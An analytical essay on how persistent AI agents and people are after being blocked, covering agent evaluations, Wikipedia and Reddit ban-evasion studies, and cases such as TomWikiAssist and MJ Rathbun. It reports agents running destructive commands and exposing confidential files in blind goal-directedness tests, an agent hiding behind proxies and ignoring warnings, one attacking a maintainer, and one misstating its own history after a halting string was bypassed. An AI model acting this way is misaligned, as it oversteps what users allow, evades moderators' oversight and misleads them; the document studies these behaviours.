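The main score does not directly measure persistence, but Everitt and colleagues compared it with two simpler measures that do. In the *Falling Tower* task, a model has to stack 15 blocks. When the tower reaches a preset height, it falls, and a message attributes the fall to wind. The model can then stop or start again. The researchers treated willingness to start again as a natural sign of goal-directedness and recorded the average height each model achieved.

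Two transcripts show the difference. A GPT-4 model stacked four blocks before its tower collapsed, and it stopped after nine steps in total. Gemini 1.5 Pro had stacked 11 blocks when its tower fell. The model wrote that it was "determined to complete this task", started again from the first block and placed all 15. Except for the Gemini models, the models ranked in the same order on this task as on the main score. Three of the eight models were Gemini models, so the match is encouraging but not strong.

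In the Falling Tower, as in a block, something interrupts the task and the agent has to decide whether to continue. But nobody has told the model to stop, and the message offers a fresh start. Trying again is also sensible because the wind may die down. Rebuilding shows that the model does not give up after a setback, but it tells us little about what the model would do if a person with authority over the tower had knocked it down on purpose.

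The task also rewards repeating an action rather than finding a new one. Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded by stacking blocks again, and a simple program that restarted after every collapse would have done the same. A version closer to testing for a route change would remove the usual way of stacking but leave another way to build the tower.

The second measure comes from the height test. It resembles the progressive-ratio schedules for rats, because a model that keeps measuring gains less from each extra reading. For an 8 cm block, one reading has a typical error of 0.8 cm. Averaging four readings cuts the error to 0.4 cm, and averaging sixteen cuts it to 0.2 cm.

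A persistent agent may also just be stuck. Everitt and colleagues warn that language models can fall into a loop when a task requires the same output repeatedly, so the test doesn't distinguish habit from deliberate effort. Weaker models did sometimes get stuck. The researchers therefore compared medians, since a few very long runs can distort an average. If nine runs take five readings each and a tenth takes 100, the mean is 14.5 but the median is still 5. The median number of readings ranked the models much as the main score did, apart from Gemini 1.5 Flash, while the mean showed much less of a pattern. Counting a blocked agent's retries would have the same weakness, and a moderator who sees only one agent can't use a median to correct for it.

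### Pressing on with the wrong task

More persistence can also mean worse judgement. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, studied agents that operate a desktop computer and described a tendency they call *blind goal-directedness*, in which an agent pursues the user's request regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. They wrote 90 tasks, 30 for each of three patterns:

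- The request looks harmless, but the context makes it harmful. One asks the agent to post the contents of a file as a comment, and the file contains a death threat.
- The request is ambiguous. One asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but there are two scripts, and agents often guess and run one that deletes everything.
- The request is contradictory or impossible. One asks the agent to protect confidential files by giving everybody full access to them.

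The researchers ran nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1, for up to 15 steps on each task. Another model judged whether the agent showed an intention of this kind and whether the agent carried it out. On a sample of 48 runs, its verdicts matched those of human reviewers 93.75% of the time.

On average, agents showed blind goal-directedness in 80.8% of tasks and fully carried out the unwanted action in 41.3%. Rates of blind goal-directedness ranged from 63.3% for Claude Opus 4 to 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers designed and refined the tasks to bring the behaviour out, so these figures don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use. Two small models had high rates of blind goal-directedness but finished the unwanted action only about a fifth of the time, apparently because they weren't capable of completing it more often.

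The contradictory and impossible tasks are closest to a block, since the agent meets an obstacle that it cannot properly overcome. The rate on these tasks was 87.4%. One task requires a 20,000 GB swap partition, an area of disk that the computer uses as extra memory. After failing through the graphical interface, agents made a route change and tried powerful terminal commands, which sometimes left the machine unable to start. In another task, agents scrolled endlessly through YouTube for a video uploaded 46 years ago, which is closer to a retry loop. Shayegani and colleagues count both as the same tendency, but only the swap partition case shows an agent trying a different method after one fails.

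The term "blind goal-directedness" is also somewhat misleading for the contradictory tasks. A person who asks an agent to protect files wants them to be safe, so an agent that opens the files to everyone follows the wording of the request but defeats its purpose. Under the definition used so far, goal-directed behaviour changes when it no longer serves the outcome. By that standard the agent is not goal-directed, at least with respect to protecting the files, though it could still be directed at completing the instruction as written. In some runs, agents cited the instruction as their reason for continuing. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that the partition was unrealistic on a 54 GB disk, then went ahead because the user had asked for it.

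Telling agents to pause before each step and reflect on the context cut Claude Opus 4's rate from 63.3% to 21.1% and GPT-4.1's from 84.4% to 44.4%, though one small model got slightly worse. A moderator normally can't see an agent's instructions, so persistence that seems to come from the model may instead occur because the operator never told it to consider whether it should continue.

### Persistence in the measures of 2026

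Several measures published in 2026 count persistence explicitly, mostly for practical or legal purposes. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) tested whether AI agents show the patterns from which courts infer intent. They asked an agent to build a working web server with a login system and introduced failures along the way. Software packages were missing, the agent lacked permission to use certain files, another program occupied the network port, and a configuration file became corrupted partway through. The order and severity of these failures varied over 50 trials.

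Gervais and Nay's *persistence index* is the number of attempts the agent makes before giving up, divided by the number of opportunities it has. If an agent has ten chances to try again and uses four, it scores 0.4. A retry loop that never stops would score 1, so the index alone is weak evidence of goal-directedness. They also counted the different approaches the agent tried, how often it referred to an earlier failure when changing its plan, and how often it drifted to a different objective.

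After a failure, the agent usually switched to another approach and almost never just repeated the failed command. It never substituted a different objective in any of the 50 trials, including those in which it gave up. It was more successful when all four kinds of failure were present than when the failures were mild. Gervais and Nay suggest that the agent tried small workarounds when the obstacles were small, but that severe obstacles forced it to abandon its tools and start again, sometimes in another programming language.

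This is good evidence that an agent can keep pursuing a task while changing its methods. It is weaker evidence about how agents respond to deliberate blocks, because every obstacle was a technical fault, and programmers want coding agents to work around faults. The missing file permission was the obstacle most like a refusal, but it was an injected error, not somebody's decision. An agent that persists through every fault might still stop at the first refusal if it distinguishes the two. If it treats them the same way, it might evade a block because it failed to recognise it.

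Some standard measures of agent quality reward the first kind of persistence. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys such measures, including *fault robustness*, which is an agent's accuracy when tools time out or return errors, divided by its normal accuracy and capped at 1. If an agent normally completes 80% of its tasks and still completes 60% with faults, it scores 0.75. The paper gives the example of an agent that gets a "page not found" error and should troubleshoot instead of abandoning the task. If developers train agents to score well on this measure, and a block reaches the agent as just another error, we should expect some persistence after blocks.

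The same survey includes a simple measure of repetition:

loop rate = 1 − (number of different actions or states / total number of steps)

An agent that submits one edit forty times has a loop rate of 1 − 1/40, or 0.975. An agent that submits an edit, appeals, emails the help line and asks another editor has a loop rate of 0. Together, the loop rate and the persistence index would separate agents that try different actions from those that keep repeating one. The loop rate depends, however, on which actions the observer counts as different. Forty appeals that each differ by a word would have a loop rate of 0 if the observer compared their exact text, and 0.975 if the observer classed them all as appeals. Repetition can also be reasonable, as when an agent checks its talk page every day for a reply.

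In the *Functional Intentionality Test*, persistence is one part of a broader score. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, proposed the test to help decide how closely people should supervise an AI system. An evaluator rates the system from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

- *purpose*, or behaviour organised around a stable objective
- *foresight*, or anticipating consequences
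- *volition*, or acting without a prompt
- *temporal commitment*, or persistence across time and disturbance
- *coherence*, or fitting means to ends consistently

The overall score is the plain average. A score below 1 is level 0, from 1 up to 2 is level 1, from 2 up to 3 is level 2, from 3 up to 3.6 is level 3, and 3.6 or above is level 4. A system earns a higher rating for temporal commitment by keeping to its plan when interrupted.

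Averaging the five dimensions limits how much persistence can count. A system that scored 4 for temporal commitment, the persistence dimension, and 0 for everything else would average 0.8 and stay at level 0, which seems right for a retry loop. A system that scored 3 on the other four dimensions would average 2.4 with a 0 for persistence and 3.0 with a 3, so persistence would move it from level 2 to level 3. Persistence may not deserve exactly a fifth of the weight, and Chiappetta and Mahari present the levels as provisional. They also say that nobody has yet validated the test and that evaluators still need to show they can agree on ratings.

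According to the paper, designers can lower a system's temporal commitment by giving it less memory, without changing the model. The rating therefore describes the whole system, including its scaffold.

These measures leave open how much persistence is desirable. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), which proposes a test of whether an AI system keeps a stable identity, defines *goal persistence* as sustaining an objective until its completion, revision or expiry. The main concern is that models give up too easily, for example by dropping their commitment to accuracy to please a user. But the definition includes conditions for stopping, which a count of attempts does not, so an agent that stops because its operator has cancelled the task would not lack goal persistence.

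### Does the score describe the agent or the observer?

In every measure so far, somebody has to decide on the goal, the options and what counts as success. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from this that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score measures how well a system fits the model an observer has chosen for it, not a property of the system itself.

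Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are weaker objections to MEG than they seem. In one, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. They conclude that MEG is too permissive. But MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect, so the mouse scores zero for getting cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest score available in that grid. That is true, but a score of zero still does not support the claim that the mouse is after cheese.

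Their argument about detail is much stronger, and it extends Scheffler's problem of the rat that touches its food before eating it. A mouse that goes to the cheese might be after that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and an observer can always make the description of the goal more specific. Each description can give a different score, and the mouse's behaviour up to that point may not favour any of them.

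They also object that MEG's causal models handle only a single agent in a passive environment. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. Appeals raise a similar problem, because an agent may write what it expects a moderator to accept, and the moderator may discount the appeal for that reason. The problem is milder if moderators follow a published policy, because an observer can then treat their decisions as part of the environment.

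Looking inside the system may not settle the matter either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task the network had learned, but it did no better than chance. This is only weak evidence against looking inside in general, because the networks were very simple and the classifier saw only their raw weights. Other researchers examine a model's activity while it runs, which may be more revealing. The result does show that two systems can do the same job with quite different internals.

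The best reply is that a score can depend on the observer's choices and still be useful for prediction. A credit score depends on which records a lender counts, but it can still predict who will repay a loan. Rajcic and Søgaard partly accept this. They are open to treating the measures as one tool among others if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions hold.

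For a blocked agent, the reply works because competing descriptions of its goal usually predict different behavior in some situation. Suppose one observer says that an agent wants its article published and another says that it wants its account back. Both may calculate a respectable score from its first three appeals. Kodaj's remedy, bringing about one outcome without the other, would then distinguish the two descriptions. The observer who correctly predicts the agent's next step has the more useful description, but doesn't have to claim that it is the only correct one.

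## What do banned people do next?

Wikipedia's log of blocks is public, so researchers have been able to follow thousands of people after moderators blocked them. Their studies give a baseline for judging AI agents. They also show that, even with people, it is hard to tell what someone is trying to do from the fact that they came back.

### After a first block

*Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) studied what Wikipedia editors did after their first temporary block. The study began with 104,245 blocks of 72,332 users and kept users whose first block was for personal attacks, harassment, disruptive editing or edit warring (repeatedly undoing other editors' changes). This excluded most spammers and vandals, who often register just to cause trouble. The study also required at least a month on the site and eight comments before the block, which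 left 6,026 users. The median block lasted one day.

| What happened after the first block | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Left during the block | 10% |
| Left within six months, including during the block | 30% |
| Received another block within a week | 15.4% |
| Received another block within six months | 38.5% |
| Never received another block | 47.7% |

The paper's introduction puts the share of users blocked again within six months at 18% instead of 38.5%, but 18% can't be right for the same users. Just over half of them eventually received a second block, and half of those received it within 32 days, so about 26% of the sample had been blocked again by then.

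The categories overlap because Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil count anyone who never receives another block as reformed, so the 47.7% includes people who left. They count an account as having left if it stopped commenting on discussion pages, which would include an editor who kept correcting articles or one who carried on under a new name.

The researchers paired each user who left during a block with one who received a first block at about the same time but stayed for at least six more months. Those who left had written and received fewer comments per day, but the comments they received came from a wider range of people, which may mean they had no close circle on the site. Among users without a block, activity did not differ between those who left and those who stayed, so the pattern seems specific to blocks.

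Comparing users who offended again with those who reformed is harder, because an active user has more chances to break a rule. So the researchers paired each repeat offender with a reformed user who had taken at least as many actions after the block as the offender took between their first and second blocks. Even so, repeat offenders had been more active before the first block. The comments they received came from a narrower group of people, perhaps because they were in long arguments with a few editors. Heavily involved users were less likely to leave after a block but also less likely to reform.

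These differences are too small to predict much about one person. A classifier that used activity and time on the site was 66.2% accurate at predicting who would leave and 60.6% accurate at predicting who would offend again within six months, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Apologies and complaints

Longer blocks did not make users less likely to offend again, but they led more of them to leave. Among users blocked for more than a day, 30% left within a month, compared with 24% of those with shorter blocks.

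Users' reactions to the block were more informative. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil searched blocked users' messages to moderators for apologies, for direct questions such as why they had been blocked, and for words like "unfair" and "unjust". Users who apologised were less likely than the baseline of about 45% to be blocked again, and users who questioned the moderators were more likely. Users who complained of unfairness were also more likely to be blocked again, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053) and did not hold in a comparison of users with similar activity and time on the site. This is weak evidence that a sense of injustice makes people defy the rules, though it may well do so.

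Users whose block a moderator shortened were significantly more likely to reform. The median reduction was only 22 hours, and block length otherwise made no difference, so the researchers suggest that a successful appeal makes the system seem fair. But moderators mostly grant appeals to people who admit fault and seem unlikely to offend again, and these people might have behaved well anyway. The study is observational and can't separate the two explanations, so a later experiment with appeals on Reddit is worth examining.

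### Returning under another account

Tracking individual accounts misses anyone who comes back under a new name. Niverthi and colleagues studied those people. They started with 19,395 groups of Wikipedia accounts, each of which moderators had traced to a single user, and merged overlapping groups to get 18,707. Many of these users had run several accounts at once, which isn't ban evasion, so the researchers used dates to find cases where one account replaced another.

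A banned account and a later account in the same group form a pair if no other account in the group was banned or created between the ban and the later account's creation. Suppose moderators ban a person's account A on 1 March and account B on 3 March, and that person opens C on 5 March and D on 9 March. Only B and C form a pair. This rule prevents one return from being counted several times.

This produced 32,661 pairs. So that a few very persistent people would not dominate the sample, the researchers kept only the first pair from each group, which left 8,551. A little under half of the groups therefore contained a return after a ban. Those groups averaged nearly four pairs each, so many of these people must have come back more than once.

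The study included only pairs of accounts that were both banned for malicious behaviour. It leaves out people who opened a new account and then edited harmlessly, so it can't show how often that happens.

To find out what sets evaders apart, Niverthi and colleagues built three comparison groups:

- For predicting who will return, they used 55,027 banned accounts with no known successor, matching each evader's first account with those that received a ban within a week of it.
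- For spotting a new account early, they used ordinary accounts opened within a day of the successor.
- For telling a successor from other troublemakers, they used unrelated banned accounts opened within a week of it.

Without matching by date, a wave of vandalism or a policy change could look like a difference between evaders and everybody else.

People who later returned had put much more into their first account.

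| Median before the first ban | Later returned | No known return |
|---|---|---|
| Time active | 18 days | 4 hours |
| Edits | 15 | 3 |
| Different pages edited | 7 | 1 |
| Time between edits | 7 hours | 3 minutes |

The evaders were also less openly offensive than other banned users. The researchers interpreted this as an attempt to avoid detection, and for some evaders it probably was. But many of the users who didn't return look like passing vandals who made three edits in an afternoon and had little reason to come back. Someone who edits seven pages over 18 days is more likely to care about a subject, or about being on Wikipedia at all. This fits the finding that heavily involved users tend to stay after a temporary block.

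Half of the new accounts appeared within about four days and 20 hours of the ban, though the gap varied widely, with a standard deviation of 255 days. The new accounts typically lasted three and a half days and made six edits before moderators banned them too.

The successors often went back to the same pages. The researchers measured this by dividing the number of pages that both accounts edited by the number that either edited. If the first account edited seven pages and the second edited two, one of them new, the overlap is 1/8, or 0.125. The average for evaders was 0.12, compared with 0.0001 when the researchers paired the first account with an unrelated banned one. However, the evaders' average could be the same if a few people returned to exactly the same pages and many went somewhere new.

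The two accounts also shared more vocabulary than unrelated pairs did (an overlap of 0.118 against 0.046), partly because people who edit the same pages need the same words. The new accounts used more words about reasoning, such as "cause" and "know", perhaps to justify their edits.

In 31.8% of pairs, the second account lasted longer than the first. Compared with the short-lived second accounts, these had changed more in how they presented themselves but overlapped slightly more with their predecessors' pages (0.136 against 0.115). This is about as close as the data come to showing a route change, meaning a new approach to the same destination. The evidence is only suggestive, because an account that survives longer also has more time to revisit old pages.

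### Predicting and detecting a return

Niverthi and colleagues trained simple statistical classifiers on these differences. They report each result as an AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen evader above a randomly chosen account from the comparison group. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

| Task | AUC |
|---|---|
| Predict from the first account whether its owner will return | 0.78 |
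| Recognise a successor after its first three edits | 0.85 |
| Tell a successor from other malicious accounts when moderators ban it | 0.90 |

Once moderators know that an account is a successor, finding its predecessor is even easier. The classifier ranked the correct predecessor in its top five, out of about 50 candidates, 99% of the time.

Predicting a return is much less useful in practice than the 0.78 makes it seem. The researchers tested the classifier with about 120 other banned accounts for each evader, a ratio that comes from how they built the data, not from a known rate of evasion. Suppose a moderator at a site with that ratio sets the classifier to catch 70% of evaders, and it also wrongly flags 30% of the other banned accounts. Among 12,100 banned accounts, it would flag 70 of the 100 evaders and 3,600 of the other 12,000, so only about 2% of the flagged accounts would belong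 to evaders. This supports Niverthi and colleagues' warning that moderators shouldn't penalise anybody on suspicion alone.

### The returns nobody sees

All of these results count only the evaders who got caught, so any observed rate of return is a lower bound, and possibly far below the true rate. Niverthi and colleagues cite a 2020 figure from Reddit that moderators there identify only 10% of evaders. If the same were true of a site where 50 of every 1,000 banned people are known to have returned, the real number would be 500.

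Missing cases also bias the description of evaders. Moderators often notice a returning user because the new account edits the same page or writes in the same way. People who move to a different subject or wait a year are harder to link to their old accounts. The known cases are therefore likely to be the clumsier ones, and they probably overstate how often and how quickly people return to the same pages. Some of the 55,027 accounts with "no known return" must also belong to people who returned undetected, which makes it harder to see how evaders differ from people who stayed away.

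Most of the figures platforms publish on ban evasion are counts without a denominator. In the first three months of 2019, Twitter suspended 100,000 accounts created by already suspended users, according to *Twitter Reports Decline in Abusive Content and Promises New Rules* (Abril, 2019). Reddit's *Q3 2024 Safety & Security Report* (2025) lists 186,739 sanctions for ban evasion between July and September 2024, against 14,555 reports of it. In the first quarter of that year, Reddit had imposed 367,959 sanctions on nearly the same number of reports. The fall in sanctions could mean fewer evaders, more careful ones or a change in how Reddit looks for them.

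Xbox (2023), Microsoft's gaming service, reported that a third of the players it temporarily suspended in 2022 received a second suspension. After it introduced a system of strikes, Xbox (2024) reported that 88% of players with a strike had not received another penalty. The two figures cover different periods and different penalties, so they don't show that strikes work better. Both figures also measure new offences rather than returns after a ban, and a player who switched to a new account could count as a success.

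Appeals are easier to count, because the person has to come forward. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals for January to June 2026. That is roughly 3.5 appeals per 100 bans, and about a tenth of the appeals succeeded. Some people who didn't appeal may have found it quicker to open another account, so the low appeal rate doesn't mean that they gave up.

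### When the forum closes instead

A platform can also close a forum without suspending its users. This avoids much of the detection problem, since the users have no need to hide. In June 2020, Reddit banned about 2,000 forums for hateful content but did not suspend their users. *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) used nearly every public Reddit comment from 2020 to track what those users did on the rest of the site.

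They compared the change in these users' behaviour with the change among other users over the same period. If affected users go from 20 comments a week to 23 while others go from 20 to 22, the estimated effect of the closure is one extra comment a week. They also created a placebo group from users of similar forums that stayed open. They focused mainly on core users, who were fairly active and had spent an especially large share of their time in the closed forums.

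Core users commented about 5% more in the remaining forums (10% according to the paper's introduction), and the increase lasted. It came from left-wing users, who commented about 15% more, while right-wing users showed no increase. Affected users also used about 20% fewer slurs outside the closed forums. Most of that drop remained when Di Lizia and Shevchenko compared comments under the same post, so it did not come mainly from people moving to politer places. Affected users were no more likely than others to leave Reddit, which suggests that few had abandoned their accounts for new ones.

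If these users had mainly wanted each other's company, we would expect them to have rebuilt their forums. Di Lizia and Shevchenko tested this by measuring how often the users replied to one another. The rate jumped in the week after the closure, probably because people were discussing it, and then returned to its earlier trend. Core users instead commented more in forums they already knew and, for a few weeks, tried new ones. A desire for somewhere to talk or argue explains this better than a desire for a particular hateful forum, but that aim is so broad that it would fit almost anything people do on Reddit.

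Some users of the closed forums may have rebuilt elsewhere. The data cover only Reddit, but Di Lizia and Shevchenko mention one closed forum that tried to move to its own website. Research that Binghamton University reported in 2021 found that people banned from Reddit or Twitter joined sites with laxer moderation, where they became more active and more toxic, though potentially with a smaller audience. An observer who watched only the original site would have seen these people stop. They had lost their accounts, while the users of the closed forums had not, which may explain part of the difference between the two groups.

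### Comparing many bans at once

Studies of single bans are hard to compare because each uses its own time span and definitions. *The Big Ban Theory* (Cerulli, Cima and colleagues, 2026) puts data on 25 actions against communities into one format. The dataset covers forum bans, post removals, and quarantines, which leave a forum open but harder to find. It contains about 38.7 million messages by 339,125 users between 2015 and 2023, mostly on Reddit.

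For each action, the dataset covers three months before and three months after, and separates activity inside the affected forum from activity elsewhere. When a forum closes, nothing can happen inside it afterwards, so the comparison has to use what the same people did elsewhere. The published totals already show large differences between forums:

| Closed forum | Change in users active elsewhere | Change in comments elsewhere |
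|---|---|---|
| r/ChapoTrapHouse (left-wing politics) | −6% | +1% |
| r/The_Donald (right-wing politics) | −18% | −28% |
| r/GunsForSale | −16% | −85% |
| r/DarkNetMarkets | −48% | −86% |

One explanation is that people who come to argue about politics can do it in many places, while people who come to trade have little reason to stay once the market is gone. If so, how people respond to a closure is a clue to what they wanted. But the two trading forums closed on the same day in March 2018, and a suicide forum closed a week earlier. Its users' comments fell by 63%, so something about that period may have mattered too. Users of an illegal market also have good reasons to drop an account.

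The totals have no comparison group either. In any three months, some of the people active at the start will stop posting, whether or not there is a ban. This is probably one reason why Cerulli and colleagues found that activity fell after nearly every action, while Di Lizia and Shevchenko, who allowed for such losses, found that core users became more active. Cerulli and colleagues encourage researchers to add matched forums that stayed open.

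The dataset also lets researchers compare how one community responded to a mild action and a severe one, because Reddit quarantined r/ChapoTrapHouse in August 2019 and banned it in June 2020. Researchers can follow 991 users from a forum banned in 2015 to Voat, a rival site, because these users, unlike ban evaders, made no effort to hide and kept their usernames.

The study by Cerulli and colleagues is less useful for studying machines because they removed accounts that appeared to be bots, including any that posted two comments at the same instant. They also removed users with fewer than ten messages in the affected forum.

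### What a return says about a person's aim

Going back to the same page after a ban suggests a continuing purpose, and some people surely have one. Someone who wants a certain claim in an article has to go to that article. But people may also return because they are angry with the moderator, attached to the community, convinced that the ban was unjust, or just used to opening Wikipedia every evening.

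Most of these motives involve goals, so it is often hard to tell which goal a person has. Behaviour can help, since an angry person is more likely to turn up on the moderator's talk page, while someone attached to editing might be content with a new subject. Overlap between pages can't separate habit from purpose, because a habitual editor also goes back to familiar pages. Neither dataset of Wikipedia bans records whether people stopped once the outcome had lost its value.

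How quickly a banned person returns is weak evidence of what they intend to do. Niverthi and colleagues suggest that people who return quickly want to resume what they were doing, while those who return later may have other intentions. But the correlation between the length of the gap and the overlap in pages edited by the old and new accounts is only −0.08, so the gap accounts for less than 1% of the variation in overlap. They also found that the new accounts made more edits per day, and suggested that evaders were more motivated the second time. Another possible explanation is that accounts that edit quickly also get caught quickly.

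How much a person gives up to return is more revealing. In *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), an interview study of how children get around age checks, a 13-year-old said she switched to a spare account after a ban because she "couldn't be bothered trying to fix" the old one. She evaded the ban because that was less trouble than appealing. By contrast, *The Islamic State's Diminishing Returns on Twitter* describes supporters who kept opening new accounts after suspensions and lost most of their followers in the process. Returning despite such losses is much better evidence of commitment. Studies disagree about how heavy the losses usually were. *Resurgent Insurgents*, which also examined jihadist accounts, found suspension less disruptive than earlier work had suggested.

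### From people to agents

The categories from these studies transfer well to AI agents. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil distinguish between blocked people who reform, those who offend again and those who leave. A blocked agent may also reform, returning when the block ends and following the rules, though this outcome is easy to overlook. Such an agent differs from one that never edits again, even though neither gives moderators any more work.

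Studies of agents need comparison groups at least as much as studies of people do. If 30% of blocked agents post on another site within a week, that is little evidence of persistence when 30% of unblocked agents do the same. Studies of agents could also borrow the practice of matching by number of actions, because an agent that runs every hour has far more chances to return than one that runs once a month. A fair comparison would give both the same number of runs after the block.

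Time to return needs a similar adjustment. A person who comes back after five days has had five days to cool off or grow angrier. If an agent runs only every five days and returns on its first run after the block, the delay comes from its schedule. For agents, the number of runs between the block and the return would be more informative than the number of days.

A banned person who opens a new account has to invent a name, start again without a reputation and sometimes find another email address. An AI agent with the tools to register may be able to open one with almost no effort, so a second account would show much less determination in an agent than in a person. *Personhood credentials* (2024), a paper on ways to prove that an account belongs to a real person, warns that AI reduces the manual work of getting a network of fake accounts running again after a platform catches it. Reddit clarified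 its rules in 2026 to prohibit creating accounts by automated or "agentic" means, though it still allows a single automated account that carries a label.

An agent does not tire as people do, and it may not feel shame. Wikipedia users who apologised were less likely to offend again, perhaps because admitting fault in public is uncomfortable, so people who do it tend to mean it. A language model can write a graceful apology in any session, but the next session may have no record of it. Moderators who have learned to trust apologies from people would need new evidence before trusting them from agents.

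The idea of one continuing individual is the hardest to apply to AI agents. Niverthi and colleagues could treat a second account as a return because the same person or organisation controlled both. With agents, the operator may stay the same while the model, memory and instructions all change. Writing style is also a poor guide, because two strangers who run the same model may produce almost identical text, and one operator who switches models may seem to be two people. A method that links human accounts by their language could therefore link unrelated agent accounts and miss real returns.

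## What have AI agents done after being blocked on public platforms?

Few public records show both what moderators did to an AI agent and what the agent did next. The most complete one comes from Wikipedia, where editors blocked TomWikiAssist in March 2026 and later questioned it on its talk page.

### TomWikiAssist on Wikipedia

Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial firm Covexent, operated the agent. It ran on Anthropic's Claude inside OpenClaw, a program that lets a model work unattended. The agent began editing articles about AI safety and forecasting in the first week of March. The events below come from The Wikipedian, and the last column shows which of the five responses the agent's behaviour fits.

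| March 2026 | What editors did | What the agent did | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Flagged its writing as AI-generated | Disclosed that it was an AI agent | None yet, because nobody had blocked it |
| Soon after | Posted a text string meant to halt Claude, then blocked the account | Fell silent | Stop |
| Less than a week later | Asked what its purpose was | Answered at length a day later and named its operator | Used its talk page, but only to answer |
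| After that answer | Posted the string again | Complained about an editor's conduct | Ask through the offered channel |
| By 12 March | Removed its access to the talk page | Posted on its blog and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents | Take the matter to another venue |

The agent's silence after the block is weak evidence about its goals, because the string had apparently already halted it. It returned only when the editor who had blocked it came back and asked a question, which it answered.

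In its complaint, the agent objected that an editor had called it a "clanker", a slur for robots, and that the string interfered with its ability to take part in a discussion. It also argued that asking for its operator's identity was an attack on a private person. Because it was blocked, it could not file the complaint on the noticeboard where editors settle such disputes, so it asked any uninvolved editor to consider filing it.

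The editors had blocked the agent from editing articles, while its complaint was about how they had treated it, so the complaint had a different aim even though it looks like a route change. In its blog post, TomWikiAssist called the block "Fair", acknowledged that it had never applied for approval as a bot, and did not ask for its account back. An agent determined to publish articles would have gained more by applying for that approval. By the strict definition, most of what made this agent famous may therefore not have been persistence after enforcement.

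### What Bryan Jacobs directed

The reports and the agent's own account mostly agree about the editing. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) reports that Jacobs thought Wikipedia lacked some important material and that the agent could do a decent job of adding it. ForkLog reports that he asked for contributions the agent found "interesting", then let it act alone and stopped monitoring it in detail. The agent wrote that Jacobs set a general direction, that it chose the articles, and that he did not review the edits before they appeared.

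News reports disagree about whether a person prompted the agent's protests. The headline of the original report, 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, says that the agent "wrote angry blogs" about the ban and does not mention a person. But Jacobs, the agent's owner, told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience. Gizmodo concluded that the agent was performing at its owner's behest, and Tom's Guide's *'I'm being censored'* says outright that a human operator directed the protests.

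Jacobs's remark doesn't establish that much. A suggestion to write about Wikipedia would explain why the blog post exists, but not why it makes the points it does. It also wouldn't explain the earlier complaint on the talk page. But Jacobs himself called the ban an "overreaction" and objected to both the halting string and the editors' efforts to find out who he was, so he shared two of the agent's three charges. He may have passed his views to the agent, or formed them by reading what it wrote.

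Jacobs, the agent's operator, may also have made the complaint possible more directly, by changing the agent's code between the two attempts to halt it. The evidence for this change comes from the editor the agent had accused, who searched the code's public history. Gizmodo reports that the string used in these attempts didn't work, but that seems to be true only of the second attempt. The agent wrote that the technique "Doesn't affect my responses", without mentioning that it had fallen silent the first time.

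We can work out whose persistence this was by asking what would have prevented each step. If nobody had changed the code, the second string would probably have silenced the agent before it complained, so its ability to continue came largely from the operator. If the scaffold had never shown the model its talk page, the model would not have seen the editor's question. The wording of the complaint and the idea of asking an uninvolved editor for help probably came from the model, since no report says that Jacobs dictated them. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that the agent waited 48 hours before posting to its blog because one of its own rules required it, so the delay does not show how long a grievance lasted.

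The case is fairly good evidence that a model can write a resourceful complaint once something prompts it to act, but poor evidence that the model would have come back to Wikipedia unprompted.

The agent's account also deserves some caution. It claimed to have been editing "for weeks" before anyone flagged it, but by The Wikipedian's dates it had been editing for less than a week. Its post about the dispute also left out the conduct complaint. A language model can fill gaps in its records with plausible text. Its claim to have chosen the articles is more believable because Jacobs said much the same.

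### HermeneuticMind

On 19 March, Wikipedia editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. According to The Wikipedian, the account was making AI-generated edits across a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It also used residential proxies, which hide the source of traffic by routing it through home internet connections. The account went silent after the report, and editors blocked it.

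After being warned, the account repeated the same action and then stopped. This may not count as ignoring an order to stop, because the warnings may not have amounted to one and may never have reached the model.

The silence is just as hard to interpret. The operator may have switched the agent off after seeing the report, or the agent may have finished its task. It is also possible that only the account stopped and the agent continued under another name. Somebody had presumably arranged the proxies, and an operator who hides an agent's network address could open a new account with little risk that editors would connect it to the old one. The proxies suggest that a person wanted to avoid detection, but they provide almost no evidence of what the model was pursuing.

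### The matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. A maintainer named Shambaugh rejected it, and a post attacking him then appeared on the agent's blog. A later post contained an apology and, according to Gizmodo, a promise to read project policies before contributing and to keep future responses "focused on the work, not the people". The later post also mentioned an apology on the page for the proposed change.

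The agent took the matter to another venue and then returned to the channel the project offered. It is unclear whether the attack was meant to get the code accepted. Public criticism can pressure a maintainer, but insulting the person who decides is a bad way to win approval. The apology could have been a better attempt at the same goal or a sign that the agent had dropped the matter.

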